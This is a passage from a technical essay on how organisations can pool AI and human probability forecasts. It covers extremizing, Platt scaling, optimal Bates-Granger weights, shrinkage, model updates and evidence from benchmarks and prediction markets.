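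The left side would be zero if m were calibrated, but the right side is positive unless the forecasters always agree. A positive value means events happen more often than m implies when m is high, and less often when m is low. The pool's underconfidence grows with the mean squared disagreement, the average of (p₁ − p₂)² over questions.

Switching to log odds doesn't solve the problem. In the example with two clues, the log-odds pool is also 80% when both forecasters say 80%. Satopää and Ungar (2015) make the general point that weighted averaging doesn't behave as if it collects information from the forecasters, so its result needs extremizing. Ranjan and Gneiting's remedy was to pass the linear pool through a curve, the cumulative beta distribution, whose two parameters are estimated from past data. Setting both parameters to 1 leaves the average unchanged (*Combining Predictive Distributions*,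 2011). Setting both to 2 would turn 75% into 84%.

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) gives another reason why averages are too moderate, which doesn't depend on forecasters having different evidence. Probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%, so random errors pull an average towards 50%. If the evidence justifies 95%, a forecaster can err by 20 points downwards but not upwards. If one forecaster's log odds are too low by 1 and another's are too high by 1, they will say 87% and 98%, which average about 93%. The log-odds pool recovers the 95%, and with many forecasters so does the median. The paper's other reason, that forecasters hold partly different information, applies to all these rules, so it is the main reason to extremize a log-odds pool.

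*Combining Multiple Probability Predictions Using a Simple Logit Model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) estimated the factor d from data. According to a summary, *Aggregating forecasts*, the paper's extremized log-odds pool had a better Brier score on real forecasts than the mean, the median and the beta-transformed pool, even though the forecasts didn't fit its statistical assumptions. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* objects that the factor is a free parameter. Someone who tries enough values will find one that would have worked on past questions but may not work on new ones.

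The factor should sometimes be below 1. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) examines when to "anti-extremize" the average, or move it towards a more cautious value. An obvious case for this is when overconfident forecasters share the same evidence, because averaging their forecasts removes little of the overconfidence.

### When the same news reaches everyone

However confident the forecasters are, averaging their log-odds gives the same result whether they update on agreed evidence before or after pooling. The linear pool generally lacks this advantage. Suppose the AI has said 90% and the analyst 60%, and then a news story appears that both agree is three times as probable if the event won't happen. With the log-odds pool, the organisation could pool the old forecasts and then update the result, or ask both forecasters to update and then pool, and it would get the same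 probability.

| Rule | Pool, then update | Update, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 50% | 54% |
| Log-odds pool | 55% | 55% |
| Log-odds pool, extremized with d = 1.5 | 70% | 58% |

The log-odds pool gives the same answer whether updating on new evidence comes before or after pooling, a property that statisticians call external Bayesianity. It holds because updating adds the same amount to each forecaster's log odds, and so adds that amount to their average. With the linear pool, the final forecast depends on which step comes first.

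Extremizing removes this property. If the forecasters update on the story before their forecasts are pooled, extremizing multiplies the story's effect by 1.5, as though each forecaster had learned something different from it. An organisation that extremizes should therefore pool the forecasts made before the news, then update the pooled forecast once for news that everyone has seen.

### Hedging and Platt scaling

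An AI forecast may need correcting before it is combined with a human one. Alur and colleagues suspected that the hedging they found in language models comes from training on human ratings of the models' answers. Changing the prompt mostly didn't help. In one of their examples, a model forecast whether César Cielo's world record in the 50-metre freestyle would stand for another month. It estimated that such a record falls in about 0.13% of weeks, which implies a more than 99% chance that the record would stand, but it lowered its answer to 97% to allow for unknowns. The record stood. This is weak evidence of a bias, because the month included the Paris Olympics and some extra caution was sensible. The stronger evidence is that correcting the models' forecasts improved their scores.

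That correction is Platt scaling. In its full form,

ln(P ÷ (1 − P)) = a × ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) + b,

where p is the original forecast and P the corrected one. A slope a above 1 pushes forecasts outwards, and the shift b raises or lowers them all. Alur and colleagues set b to zero and a to √3, about 1.73, a value from theoretical work by Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden. This turns 60% into 67% and 85% into 95%. On 498 ForecastBench questions it improved the Brier score of an average of ten runs from 0.1140 to 0.1076. The gain came mainly from forecasts between 20% and 40% and between 60% and 80%. Forecasts on the wrong side of 50% get worse, so the method only works for a system that is usually right about the direction.

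Alur and colleagues show that extremizing a log-odds pool is identical to applying Platt scaling to it without the shift, with a in place of d. But Platt scaling can correct one forecaster's caution, while extremizing a pool also allows for evidence that the forecasters don't share. An organisation needs to know whether the developer has already applied Platt scaling. If an AI system scaled with a = √3 reports 90%, its uncorrected forecast was 78%. Extremizing the pool because "AI systems hedge" would then correct the same caution twice.

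Groups of people also forecast too cautiously. When Alur and colleagues applied the same formula to the superforecasters' median forecasts, a slope of 1.72 gave the best score.

### Asking a model to merge the forecasts

An organisation could give a language model all the forecasts and their reasoning and ask it for one probability, instead of using a formula. Alur and colleagues compared three ways of doing this, with ten forecasts for each question.

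| Method | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|
| A model picks the best of the ten forecasts | 0.1191 |
| A model reads all ten and writes its own forecast | 0.1168 |
| Plain average | 0.1140 |
| A model searches for facts that would settle disagreements | 0.1125 |

The model that had to pick one of the ten forecasts chose one of the three most accurate 29.7% of the time, about as often as a random choice would, though it mostly avoided the three worst. A model that reads only the forecasts has no evidence beyond what the forecasters had.

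The bottom row describes the supervisor in Bridgewater's system. The supervisor searches for disputed facts, such as the right base rate, then proposes a new forecast and rates its confidence in it. The system uses the new forecast only if that rating is high and otherwise keeps the plain average. This limits the damage a bad supervisor can do.

Its advantage over the average is only 0.0015. A single forecast scored 0.1182 in one of the team's comparisons and 0.1199 in another, so chance alone can move such scores by a similar amount, although an average of ten is steadier. The complete system's reported score on these questions is 0.1076, the same as the plain average with Platt scaling, so these figures don't show that the supervisor adds anything once Platt scaling is applied. This fits with Murphy's poor result from a similar supervisor. Platt scaling also uses far fewer resources, as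 it needs no extra searches.

### Rules fitted to past forecasts

An organisation with enough resolved questions can fit a rule for combining forecasts to its own record. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, tested this with 70 language models from ForecastBench. They formed 16 overlapping groups, each made up of models that had all answered at least 1,000 of the same questions. In each group, they tested whether two weaker models combined could match the most accurate one. They fitted the rule for each of 1,121 pairs on half of the questions and tested it on the other half.

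| Rule | Pairs that matched or beat the group's best model | Pairs that matched or beat both of their members |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted linear pool | 28% | 96% |
| Fitted log-odds pool | 7% | 91% |
| Plain average | 6% | 66% |
| Plain log-odds pool | 5% | 61% |

In 11 of the 16 groups, at least one fitted linear pair matched the best model. Using three models raised this to 12 groups, and using four or five brought it back to 11. Peng and colleagues also tried fixed rules that theorists had designed for cases where nobody knows how much evidence the forecasters share. One rule would turn 90% and 60% into 81%. Under most of these rules, between 3% and 4% of pairs matched the best model, which was no better than the plain average.

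The large lead of the fitted linear pool doesn't mean that averaging probabilities is better than averaging log odds. Peng and colleagues didn't require the weights to add up to 1. In one group, the best linear pair was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a weight of 0.45 and Mistral Large with a weight of 0.23. If both models say 50%, this pool gives 34%. It lowers every forecast as well as combining them, which helps if the models overestimate how often things happen. In the five groups where Peng and colleagues saw the clearest gains from pairing, the weights of the best linear pair added up to less than 0.8. The fitted log-odds pool has no constant term, so it gives 50% when both models say 50%.

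Correcting each model separately didn't fully reproduce the gains from pairing models. After Platt scaling with a shift, the best weaker model matched the group's best in 7 groups, compared with 11 for the best pair. The pairs had more chances to match it by luck, though, because 17 weaker models form 136 pairs.

In a fitted log-odds pool, the sum of the weights acts as the extremizing factor. For the best pair in each group, this sum was between 0.76 and 1.10 in 14 of the 16 groups, so these pairs needed little or no extremizing. This is probably because language models learn from much of the same text and so have little separate evidence to combine. These results are a reason not to assume that the factor of 1.73 from Alur and colleagues suits every set of AI forecasts.

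Peng and colleagues split the questions at random, so closely related questions could fall in both halves. An organisation has to fit its rule to old questions and use it on new ones, which is harder. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, did this with 15 language models that could not search the web. Douven fitted rules to 160 prediction-market questions that had resolved before September 2025 and tested them on 94 that resolved later, after all the models' training data ended.

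| Rule | Mean Brier score on the 94 later questions |
|---|---|
| Median | 0.343 |
| Plain average | 0.313 |
| Neural network | 0.264 |
| Always answering 50% | 0.25 |
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a probability) | 0.241 |

The fitted rules were far better than the plain average, but the regression was only slightly better than answering 50% every time, and the neural network was worse. The plain average was no better than chance at telling events that happened from events that didn't, and it scored 0.313, so the models must have been badly overconfident. Extremizing their average would have made the score worse, so the finding that models hedge doesn't hold for every model and set-up.

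Douven attributes the gain to the models' different errors. The regression gave more weight to models whose errors were less like the others', and a model's accuracy hardly affected its weight. Nine of the 15 models got negative weights, so a high forecast from one of them lowered the combined forecast. But much of the gain may have come from moving forecasts towards 50%. Douven found that a formula using only the difference between two models' forecasts scored 0.243, and that formula can't give an answer below 27% or above 73%. The regression also beat the plain average on only 46 of the 94 questions, so its lead came from large gains on a minority of them.

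A record of 160 questions is too short to estimate 15 weights reliably. Even a single factor fitted to one set of questions may not work on another. When Alur and colleagues fitted Platt scaling to an older set of questions, the fitted version scored 0.1104 on ForecastBench, which was better than no correction but worse than the 0.1076 from assuming a factor of √3. An organisation with only a few dozen resolved questions is safer with an unfitted average of probabilities or log odds. It should extremize that average only if it has asked what each forecaster knows and found that their evidence differs.

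## How much weight the AI forecast should get

A plain average gives the analyst and the AI system equal weight. If the AI is more accurate, it should get more weight. How much more depends on the size of its advantage and on how far apart the two forecasts usually are, because an analyst who is slightly less accurate than the AI can still improve the combined forecast by being wrong on different questions.

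### The best weight for two forecasts

Let a be the AI's forecast, h the human's forecast and w the human's weight in a linear pool, so that the pooled forecast is wh + (1 − w)a. For any outcome y, multiplying out gives

(pool − y)² = w(h − y)² + (1 − w)(a − y)² − w(1 − w)(h − a)².

Now average over many questions. Write B_H and B_A for the two mean Brier scores and D for the mean squared disagreement, the average of (h − a)². Then

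pool's Brier score = wB_H + (1 − w)B_A − w(1 − w)D.

The last term is the gain from disagreement. As w increases, the pool's score changes at the rate B_H − B_A − (1 − 2w)D. Setting this to zero gives the best human weight:

w = 1/2 − (B_H − B_A) ÷ (2D).

Suppose the AI's Brier score is 0.100, the human's is 0.110 and D is 0.02, so the two forecasts typically differ by about 14 percentage points. The human weight is then 1/2 − 0.010 ÷ 0.04 = 25%, and the pool scores 0.09875, better than either forecaster. With that weight, the manager would combine the human's forecast of 40% and the AI's forecast of 65% into 59%. In the table, the AI's score stays at 0.100 and D at 0.02, while the human's score varies.

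| Human's Brier score | Best human weight | Pool with the best weight | Pool with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.100 | 50% | 0.0950 | 0.0950 |
| 0.105 | 37.5% | 0.0972 | 0.0975 |
| 0.110 | 25% | 0.09875 | 0.1000 |
| 0.115 | 12.5% | 0.0997 | 0.1025 |
| 0.120 | 0% | 0.1000 | 0.1050 |

The human weight reaches zero when the accuracy gap equals D. This happens if the AI already makes full use of everything the human knows. Any difference between the two forecasts is then error on the human's part, and it raises the human's expected Brier score by the square of that difference. If the gap is larger than D, the formula gives a negative weight, which most organisations would replace with zero.

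A weight that is off by e makes the pool's score worse by D × e². In this example, a 10-point error worsens the score by only 0.0002, but a 25-point error worsens it by 0.00125, which cancels the whole gain from pooling.

The formula is a version of one from economics. Bates and Granger (1969), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers and found that the combination could have a lower mean squared error than either set. They objected to the habit of keeping the better forecast and throwing the other away, because the rejected one "nearly always contains some useful independent information". Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023), in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, restate the Bates-Granger weight in terms of the variances of the two forecasters' errors and the covariance between them. For probability forecasts, with Brier scores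 in place of the variances and C for the average product of the two errors, it becomes

w = (B_A − C) ÷ (B_A + B_H − 2C).

The denominator of this fraction equals D, so the two formulas agree. In the example, C is 0.095, and (0.100 − 0.095) ÷ 0.02 is again 25%. The correlation between the errors is high, about 0.9, because each event either happens or doesn't. If it happens, forecasts of 70% and 80% are both too low.

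Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, extended the idea to any number of forecasters with positive weights that add up to 1. Their result, now known as the ambiguity decomposition, is

pool's error = weighted average of the members' errors − ambiguity,

where the errors are squared and the ambiguity is the weighted average of each member's squared distance from the pool. They pointed out that nobody needs to know the outcomes to measure the ambiguity. An organisation can therefore estimate D from every question that both sides have answered, including those that won't resolve for years, and needs outcomes only for the accuracy gap. They also showed that, at the best weights, each member's error minus its own squared distance from the pool is the same for every member with a positive weight. In the example that figure is 0.110 − 0.01125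 for the human and 0.100 − 0.00125 for the AI, and both equal 0.09875.

The accuracy gap is harder to estimate. On ForecastBench's market questions, the best AI system led the superforecasters by 0.0047, with a standard error of about 0.012. The two sides answered different questions, so their D is unknown. If D were 0.02, the best human weight would be about 38%, but the 95% interval would run from below zero to 97%. Public benchmarks are therefore little help in choosing a weight, so an organisation needs its own forecasting record.

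### Learning the weight from a record

The best weight is also the slope of a regression line. It equals the average of (h − a)(y − a) divided by D, so it measures how far the outcomes lie from the AI's forecasts toward the human's. Elliott (2011), in *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts*, credits Granger and Ramanathan (1984) with showing that such a regression gives the Bates-Granger weights. A question on which the forecasts differ by 25 points counts 25 times as much in D as one on which they differ by five, and a hundred questions on which both sides said 3% provide almost no information about the weight.

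*Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of over 50 years of research, describes several ways Bates and Granger proposed to estimate weights from past errors. The simplest ignores the correlation between forecasters and weights each one by the inverse of its mean squared error. According to the review, later studies found that this worked better than estimating the correlations. But for probability forecasts, these weights barely differ from a plain average. In the example, the human would get 48% instead of 25%. A human with a Brier score of 0.120, whose best weight is zero, would still get 45%.

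Another approach updates the weights after every question. Each forecaster starts with a weight of 1. When a question resolves, the organisation multiplies each weight by exp(−s ÷ 2), where s is that forecaster's Brier score on the question, then divides the weights by their sum to form the next pool. Suppose the AI forecasts 65% and the analyst 40% on the first question. If the event happens, the AI scores 0.1225 and the analyst scores 0.36, so the analyst's share of the weight falls from 50% to 47%. If the event doesn't happen, the analyst's share rises to 53%.

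This multiplicative rule comes with a guarantee about regret, the amount by which the pool's total score ends up worse than that of the best forecaster in hindsight. With N forecasters, the regret can't exceed 2 ln N, which is 1.39 for two. The proof tracks the sum of the weights, which starts at N. Because exp(−(p − y)² ÷ 2) is a concave function of the forecast p, each question multiplies the sum by at most exp(−pool's score ÷ 2). At the end the sum is therefore at most N × exp(−pool's total ÷ 2). It is also at least as large as the best forecaster's own weight, exp(−best total ÷ 2). Comparing the two gives

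pool's total ≤ best forecaster's total + 2 ln N.

This holds for any sequence of forecasts and outcomes, even if a forecaster suddenly becomes much worse. But the comparison is with the best single forecaster, and the best mix of forecasters may do better. In the example, the human's share would fall on average from 50% to the ideal 25% after about 220 questions, then keep falling towards zero and lose the gain from pooling.

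An organisation can avoid this by applying the same rule to ready-made mixes, for example by treating pools with human weights of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% as five forecasters. Its total would then be within 2 ln 5 = 3.2 of the best pool's total. Over 1,000 questions that is 0.0032 per question, still more than the 0.00125 that pooling gains in the example. The guarantee protects well against relying on a source that fails badly, but it is too loose to secure small improvements.

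Learning the weights is harder for log-odds pools, because the log score sets no limit on the penalty for a single confident mistake. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2022) shows that no method of learning the weights can then guarantee that average regret will shrink. Suppose that, in a run of 100 questions, a forecaster with half the weight gives an event a probability of e^−100, practically zero, while the other gives it 50%. If the event happens, the pool's log score on that question is about −50, and the pool can never make up the loss, even if the other forecaster is perfect from then on.

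Neyman and Roughgarden avoid this problem by assuming that the forecasters are calibrated. Over T questions, their algorithm's expected total regret, measured against the best fixed weights in hindsight, then grows no faster than √T × log T, so the regret per question shrinks towards zero. The result still holds if no forecaster understates the chance of any outcome by more than a constant factor. A model that hedges easily meets this condition, but one that gives 0.1% to events with a 10% chance understates them by a factor of 100. Limiting extreme forecasts is a simpler defence, and log-odds pools need it anyway.

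### Weighting by contribution

An organisation can weight forecasters by how much the group would lose without them, rather than by how accurate each one is. Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, score a person's contribution as the average change in the group's score when that person is left out. They drop anyone whose contribution isn't positive and weight the rest by the size of their contribution. In data from 1,233 people forecasting almost 200 events, this beat both an unweighted average and weights based on each person's own accuracy. In slides for the Good Judgment Project, the research project that produced the superforecasters, Chen explains that the method rewards people who know something the crowd doesn't. Someone who repeats a good consensus can have an excellent Brier score but contribute nothing.

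*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) found something similar among AI models. It tested every way of dividing five forecasts per question among five models, with at most three from any one model. The best team took two forecasts from a model fine-tuned for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 ranked only third when the models worked alone, but excluding it lowered the team's score by about 1.7 points, on a scale where answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Excluding Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5 lowered the score by less than 0.1, because their forecasts were so alike that either could largely replace the other. The exact figures are uncertain because the test used only 113 questions and the paper gives no confidence intervals.

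Contribution weighting suits crowds better than pairs. In the two-forecaster example, the equal-weighted pool and the AI alone both score 0.100, so the human's contribution is zero and the method would drop the human, even though the human's best weight is 25%. In general, the human's contribution to an equal-weighted pair is positive only if the accuracy gap is less than half of D, but the human's best weight is positive for any gap up to D. An organisation with ten analysts and several AI systems can use the method, but a manager with one analyst and one AI system should estimate the weight directly.

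### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Estimated weights often do worse than equal ones, a finding economists call the forecast combination puzzle. Elliott demonstrated this using the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a long-running panel of US economic forecasters. Elliott formed 9,015 groups of three people who had forecast real GDP in at least 15 of the same quarters, estimated the best weights on the first two-thirds of each group's record and tested them on the rest. The estimated weights necessarily did better than the plain average on the data used to fit them, but the plain average did better on the later data in more than half of the groups.

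Part of the explanation is that estimating weights can gain little over using equal ones. Elliott shows that the panel's members had similar error variances and strongly correlated errors, with only one negative correlation among 1,229 pairs. Under these conditions the best weights are often close to equal. The rest of the explanation is noise in the estimates. When equal weights are best, estimating weights can only add error, which is how Smith and Wallis explained the puzzle in 2009.

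In the example, the difference between the two Brier scores on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.09, assuming that the forecasters don't disagree more on hard questions than on easy ones. The standard error of the estimated weight after n questions is then about 2.2 ÷ √n. The table shows how much this error raises the Brier score on average, compared with using the best weight of 25%. Equal weights raise it by 0.00125 however many questions there are.

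| Resolved questions | Standard error of the weight | Average cost of the estimated weight | Average cost after shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 44 points | 0.0040 | 0.0010 |
| 80 | 25 points | 0.0012 | 0.0006 |
| 200 | 16 points | 0.0005 | 0.0004 |
| 1,000 | 7 points | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

With fewer than about 80 questions, equal weights do better than the estimate, even though the true best weight is 25%. (Limiting the estimate to between 0% and 100% would reduce its cost in short records.)

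Shrinking means moving the estimate part of the way towards equal weights. Elliott traces the idea in forecast combination to work by Diebold and Pauly in 1990. For the example, the best amount of shrinkage is

weight used = (n × estimated weight + 80 × 50%) ÷ (n + 80),

as if equal weights already had 80 questions of evidence behind them. If 40 questions suggest a human weight of 5%, the organisation should use 35%. The right number is larger than 80 if the true weight is closer to 50%, and smaller if it is further away. Nobody knows it in advance, but shrinking by roughly the right amount is much safer than not shrinking at all. Equal weights are a reasonable starting point as long as the public evidence shows the best people and the best AI systems roughly level. For an analyst with no special record, the starting weight should be lower.

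It is also hard to prove that equal weights are wrong. In simulations of numerical forecasts, Frazier and colleagues set the true best weight at 25%, fitted the weight on half of the data and tested it against equal weights on the other half. With fewer than 1,000 observations, the test detected the difference less than half the time. So an organisation that finds no significant difference between its fitted weights and a plain average has learned very little about which is better.

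The success of the fitted linear pools that Peng and colleagues tested doesn't contradict this, because they fitted each pair on at least 500 questions and their weights could also correct the models' overestimates. A short record has too few questions to reliably fit weights or correct overestimates.

### When the model changes

The puzzle also has a cause that more data can't fix. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) notes that weights can perform badly because the process behind the data has changed. This happens with AI systems every time a developer replaces the model. The new model has almost no record, and the old model's record probably understates how well the new one forecasts.

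The weights are sensitive to such changes. In January 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute estimated that AI forecasts improve by 0.017 Brier points a year. If D stayed at 0.02, a year of progress at that rate would lower the best human weight by 42 percentage points, which would take an analyst from 50% to 8%.

When a new model arrives, an organisation could keep the old weight, discount old scores, project the trend, or test the new model on questions that resolve quickly. Suppose the analyst and the old model both scored 0.110 over 200 questions. The new model arrives six months after the old one, and 30 of its questions have resolved. The table shows the average weight each method would give the human forecast in two cases, one where the new model's true score is 0.100 and one where it is no better than the old model.

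| Method | New model scores 0.100 (best human weight 25%) | New model scores 0.110 (best human weight 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old weight | 50% | 50% |
| Count each old question as a fifth of a new one | 39% | 50% |
| Assume half a year of average progress | 29% | 29% |
| Compare the old and new models on fast-resolving questions | 25% | 50% |

Keeping the old weight is safe if the new model is only slightly better. In the middle column, the pool's score is 0.00125 worse than with the best weight, and the pool still does as well as the new model alone. The loss is larger if the new model is much better. If it scored 0.080 and D rose to 0.03, the analyst's best weight would be zero, and keeping the analyst at 50% would make the pool's score 0.0075 worse.

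Discounting old scores lets the weights adapt on their own, but slowly, and it makes them noisier. *Forecast combinations* describes this as the general problem with discounting and with using only the most recent errors. If each question counts 5% less than the one after it, even a very long record is worth only about 39 equally weighted questions. Discounting when the model changes also makes more sense than discounting steadily with time, because last year's score is still good evidence if the model is the same.

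AI forecasting has improved quickly, so the trend is evidence of how well an updated model will forecast. But the average rate of progress describes the leading systems, and an update may be a cheaper model or one that is better at programming but not at forecasting. Assuming only part of the expected progress would limit the error when an update falls short of the trend.

The quick test is usually the best option because the analyst doesn't have to take part. The organisation gives both models several hundred questions that resolve within a few weeks, then adds the difference between their scores to the analyst's old gap:

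B_H − B_new = (B_H − B_old) + (B_old − B_new).

If the two models' forecasts typically differ by 10 percentage points, 500 questions would measure the difference in their scores with a standard error of about 0.003, which corresponds to an error of 7 percentage points in the weight. The old comparison with the analyst, based on 200 questions, contributes a larger error, about 16 points. Using questions that have already resolved would be even faster, but it would bring back the risk of leaks.

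This method assumes that improvement on questions that resolve quickly carries over to the questions the organisation cares about. A model that has become better at forecasting next week's share prices may be no better at forecasting an election two years away. The organisation can at least measure D between the new model and the analyst immediately, using questions that are still open. If D has risen sharply, the old weight is no longer reliable, although the organisation can't tell from D alone which side has become more accurate.

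### Separate weights by subject and time horizon

An analyst who follows one country closely probably deserves more weight on its elections than on its currency. Peng and colleagues found that AI models' accuracy also differed greatly between finance and politics. The best single model in each group had a Brier score between 0.210 and 0.247 on finance questions and between 0.075 and 0.111 on politics questions. Fitted linear pools were particularly effective in finance, perhaps because the best model left more room for improvement. The groups contained different models and questions, so the subject may not explain these differences.

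Separate weights are hard to estimate because each needs its own record of resolved questions. If an organisation splits 240 resolved questions by three subjects and two time horizons, each of the six combinations has about 40 questions, and each weight has a standard error of about 35 points. Using the six unadjusted estimates would help only if the true weights differed by more than that. It is better to estimate one overall weight, then shrink each subject's estimate towards it in the same way as the overall estimate is shrunk towards 50%.

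D can differ between subjects too, and measuring it doesn't require outcomes. If the accuracy gap were 0.010 in every subject, the best human weight would be 17% where D is 0.015 and 40% where D is 0.05. But a larger D may just mean that the analyst is guessing, in which case the accuracy gap is larger too. An organisation should check the gap on at least some resolved questions before giving the analyst more weight.

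The weight is hardest to set for long-range questions because they resolve last. After a year of records, almost all the evidence comes from questions that took less than a year. Applying a weight based on those questions to a ten-year forecast assumes that the AI's lead or deficit is the same at ten years as at three months, which can't be tested until enough long-range questions resolve. Until then, the weight for long-range questions should stay closer to its starting value.

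### What no fixed yes-or-no rule can guarantee

Many decisions are yes or no. The manager, for example, might sign the contract if the pooled forecast is above 50%. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) studied fixed rules that turn forecasters' probabilities into a yes or no, and measured accuracy as the share of correct calls. They proved that, even when every forecaster is perfectly calibrated, a rule that is never less accurate than the least accurate forecaster must essentially always defer to the same forecaster. Any other rule, including averaging, majority voting and trusting whoever is more confident, will be less accurate than every forecaster in some situations.

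A small example, built with the method of their proof, shows how averaging can fail. The AI and the analyst each answer 64 questions.

| Questions | AI's forecast | Analyst's forecast | Events that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90% | 40% | 0 |
| 27 | 90% | 100% | 27 |
| 2 | 100% | 40% | 2 |
| 3 | 40% | 90% | 0 |
| 27 | 100% | 90% | 27 |
| 2 | 40% | 100% | 2 |

The AI and the analyst are both perfectly calibrated. For each of them, 27 of the 30 events given 90% happened, as did two of the five given 40%. Answering yes above 50% gets 59 questions right using either forecaster alone, but 58 using the average of their forecasts. The average gets all six questions wrong where one forecaster gave 90% and the other 40%, because it is 65% and none of those events happened. Calibration is measured over a forecaster's whole record, so a perfectly calibrated forecaster can still be poorly calibrated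 on the questions where the other disagrees.

The theorem doesn't cover rules learned from a joint record of forecasts and outcomes. Someone who had seen enough of these questions would notice that the answer is always no when the forecasts are 90% and 40%, and would get all 64 right. The theorem also doesn't apply when something is known about how the forecasts are related, for example that the forecasters' errors are independent. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg argue that people and AI systems can't generally count on independence, so they put more hope in learning.

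The theorem also does not cover probabilities scored with the Brier score. The ambiguity decomposition shows that a linear pool with positive weights that add up to 1 never scores worse than its worst member. In the example, the averaged forecasts score 0.047, which is better than the 0.061 that the AI and the analyst each score, even though the average produces one more wrong call. Pooling therefore gives an organisation some protection if it can act in degrees, by buying partial insurance or signing a smaller contract, that it would not have if it faced a yes-or-no decision.

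The theorem's one exception is a calibrated forecaster who gives exactly 0% or 100%. The others can safely defer to that forecast, because no further information could change it. One side could therefore make all the decisions while the other only corrects obvious errors, such as a misread date or an event that has already happened. A forecast of 95% isn't enough, because it may be much less reliable when the two sides disagree.

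## What human forecasts still add to AI forecasts

Combining a weaker forecaster's forecasts with a stronger one's can improve on the stronger forecaster only if the mean squared disagreement between them is larger than the gap between their Brier scores. Whether human forecasts meet this condition depends on whose forecasts they are. Prediction-market prices still improve AI forecasts substantially. A panel of top forecasters would probably improve the forecasts of a good team of bots slightly, and a single expert who knows only what the AI knows may not improve the AI's forecasts at all.

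### Pools of AI and market prices

In the best-known favourable result, Alur and colleagues had their system forecast 322 prediction markets on politics, economics and technology that resolved in April and May 2025. It forecast each market as of five dates, for a total of 1,610 questions. The system was less accurate than the market price, with a mean Brier score of 0.1258 against 0.1106. But a weighted average of the two, with 33% on the AI and 67% on the market, scored 0.106, better than either. They scored each question using weights fitted to the other questions.

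The accuracy gap is 0.0152, so a gain like this is possible only if D is larger than that. Putting the 33% weight into the formula for the best weight gives a D of about 0.045, which means that the AI and the market typically differed by 21 percentage points. With that D, the pool should score 0.1057, which agrees with the reported 0.106. On 1,750 markets still open in August 2025, the mean squared difference between the AI's forecasts and the prices was 0.052.

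The exact weights are much less certain. The 95% interval for the AI's weight runs from 12% to 47%, and this may be too narrow because five forecasts on one market share a single outcome. The test was also a backtest, so it couldn't distinguish a real contribution by the AI from the effect of any later news that leaked to it. Alur and colleagues checked how much leaks changed their scores on ForecastBench, but not on these markets.

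The live test avoids this problem. On 64 markets that closed within days, the AI scored 0.1002 and the market 0.1111. If D was 0.052 there too, a plain average of the two would have scored about 0.093. This rough estimate comes from a small sample, but its direction matches the backtest.

On 76 market questions from ForecastBench, however, pooling the AI's forecasts with the market price didn't improve its score. The AI scored 0.075 alone and 0.079 in a pool that gave it 87% of the weight. The likely reason is that the AI had already seen the price. Alur and colleagues report that including the price in their system's prompt improved its score on these questions from 0.085 to 0.075, while the price alone scored 0.096. So the human forecasts did help, but through the prompt, which left little for pooling to add.

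*ForecastGym* (2026), a benchmark published in November, found that blending AI forecasts with the market price did no better than the market price alone. It averaged four models' forecasts and blended that average with the market price, once with equal weights and once with the weights that had worked best in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024), an early test of an AI system against human crowds.

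| Test | AI's weight | Market or crowd alone | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* | 20% | 0.149 | 0.146 |
| Alur and colleagues, 1,610 questions | 33% | 0.1106 | 0.106 |
| *ForecastGym* | 20% | 0.176 | 0.179 |
| *ForecastGym* | 50% | 0.176 | 0.189 |

These results are consistent. The four models in *ForecastGym* averaged 0.219, which was 0.043 worse than the market. Both blends imply a D of about 0.035, which is less than the gap, so no positive weight on the models could have helped. In Bridgewater's test, the gap was about a third as large and D was somewhat larger.

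All of these comparisons test whether AI improves on the market's forecast. There is little doubt that the market's forecast improves on AI alone. Adding it improved the score of Bridgewater's AI from 0.126 to 0.106, and that of the *ForecastGym* models from 0.219 to 0.179. But a market price combines the views of many people who have money at stake, and some of the traders may now be bots, so an organisation can't assume that its own analyst would help as much.

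There is some evidence that very good forecasters have information that neither market prices nor typical models' forecasts reflect. Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) fitted one formula to the market price alone and another to the price and a forecast, then measured how much adding the forecast raised the log score. Across 25 ForecastBench rounds from 2024 to 2026, the models' forecasts raised it by about 0.001, with no improvement over time, while superforecasters' forecasts raised it by about 0.09. If the price alone gave a 70% probability to what happened, a gain of 0.09 would typically raise that to 77%, while the models' gain would barely change it.

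The human figure comes from 23 superforecasters and 56 questions in a single round in 2024. On those questions, their lead over the models had a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.177, so it could be large or negligible. The models mostly worked from standard prompts, without the repeated searches that specialised systems run. Systems entered by outside teams did better, at 0.004, but most of that came from one round. The result from Vaticinus Research, which develops forecasting systems itself, is a good reason to expect superforecasters to improve on a chatbot that stays close to the market price, but a weaker reason to expect them to improve on the best AI systems of late 2026.

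### Pools of AI and individual experts

The clearest negative result comes from a contest to predict which of 30 technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would raise the most money. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) collected predictions from models and people in late 2025, before anyone knew the totals. Each model compared every pair of projects in both orders, making 870 comparisons. A group of 346 managers divided the same comparisons among themselves, and three investors with MBA training each ranked all 30 projects.

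Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced a ranking that correlated at 0.74 with the true one. The best investor reached 0.45, and the managers' combined ranking reached 0.19. Combining Gemini with the best investor gave 0.67, worse than Gemini alone.

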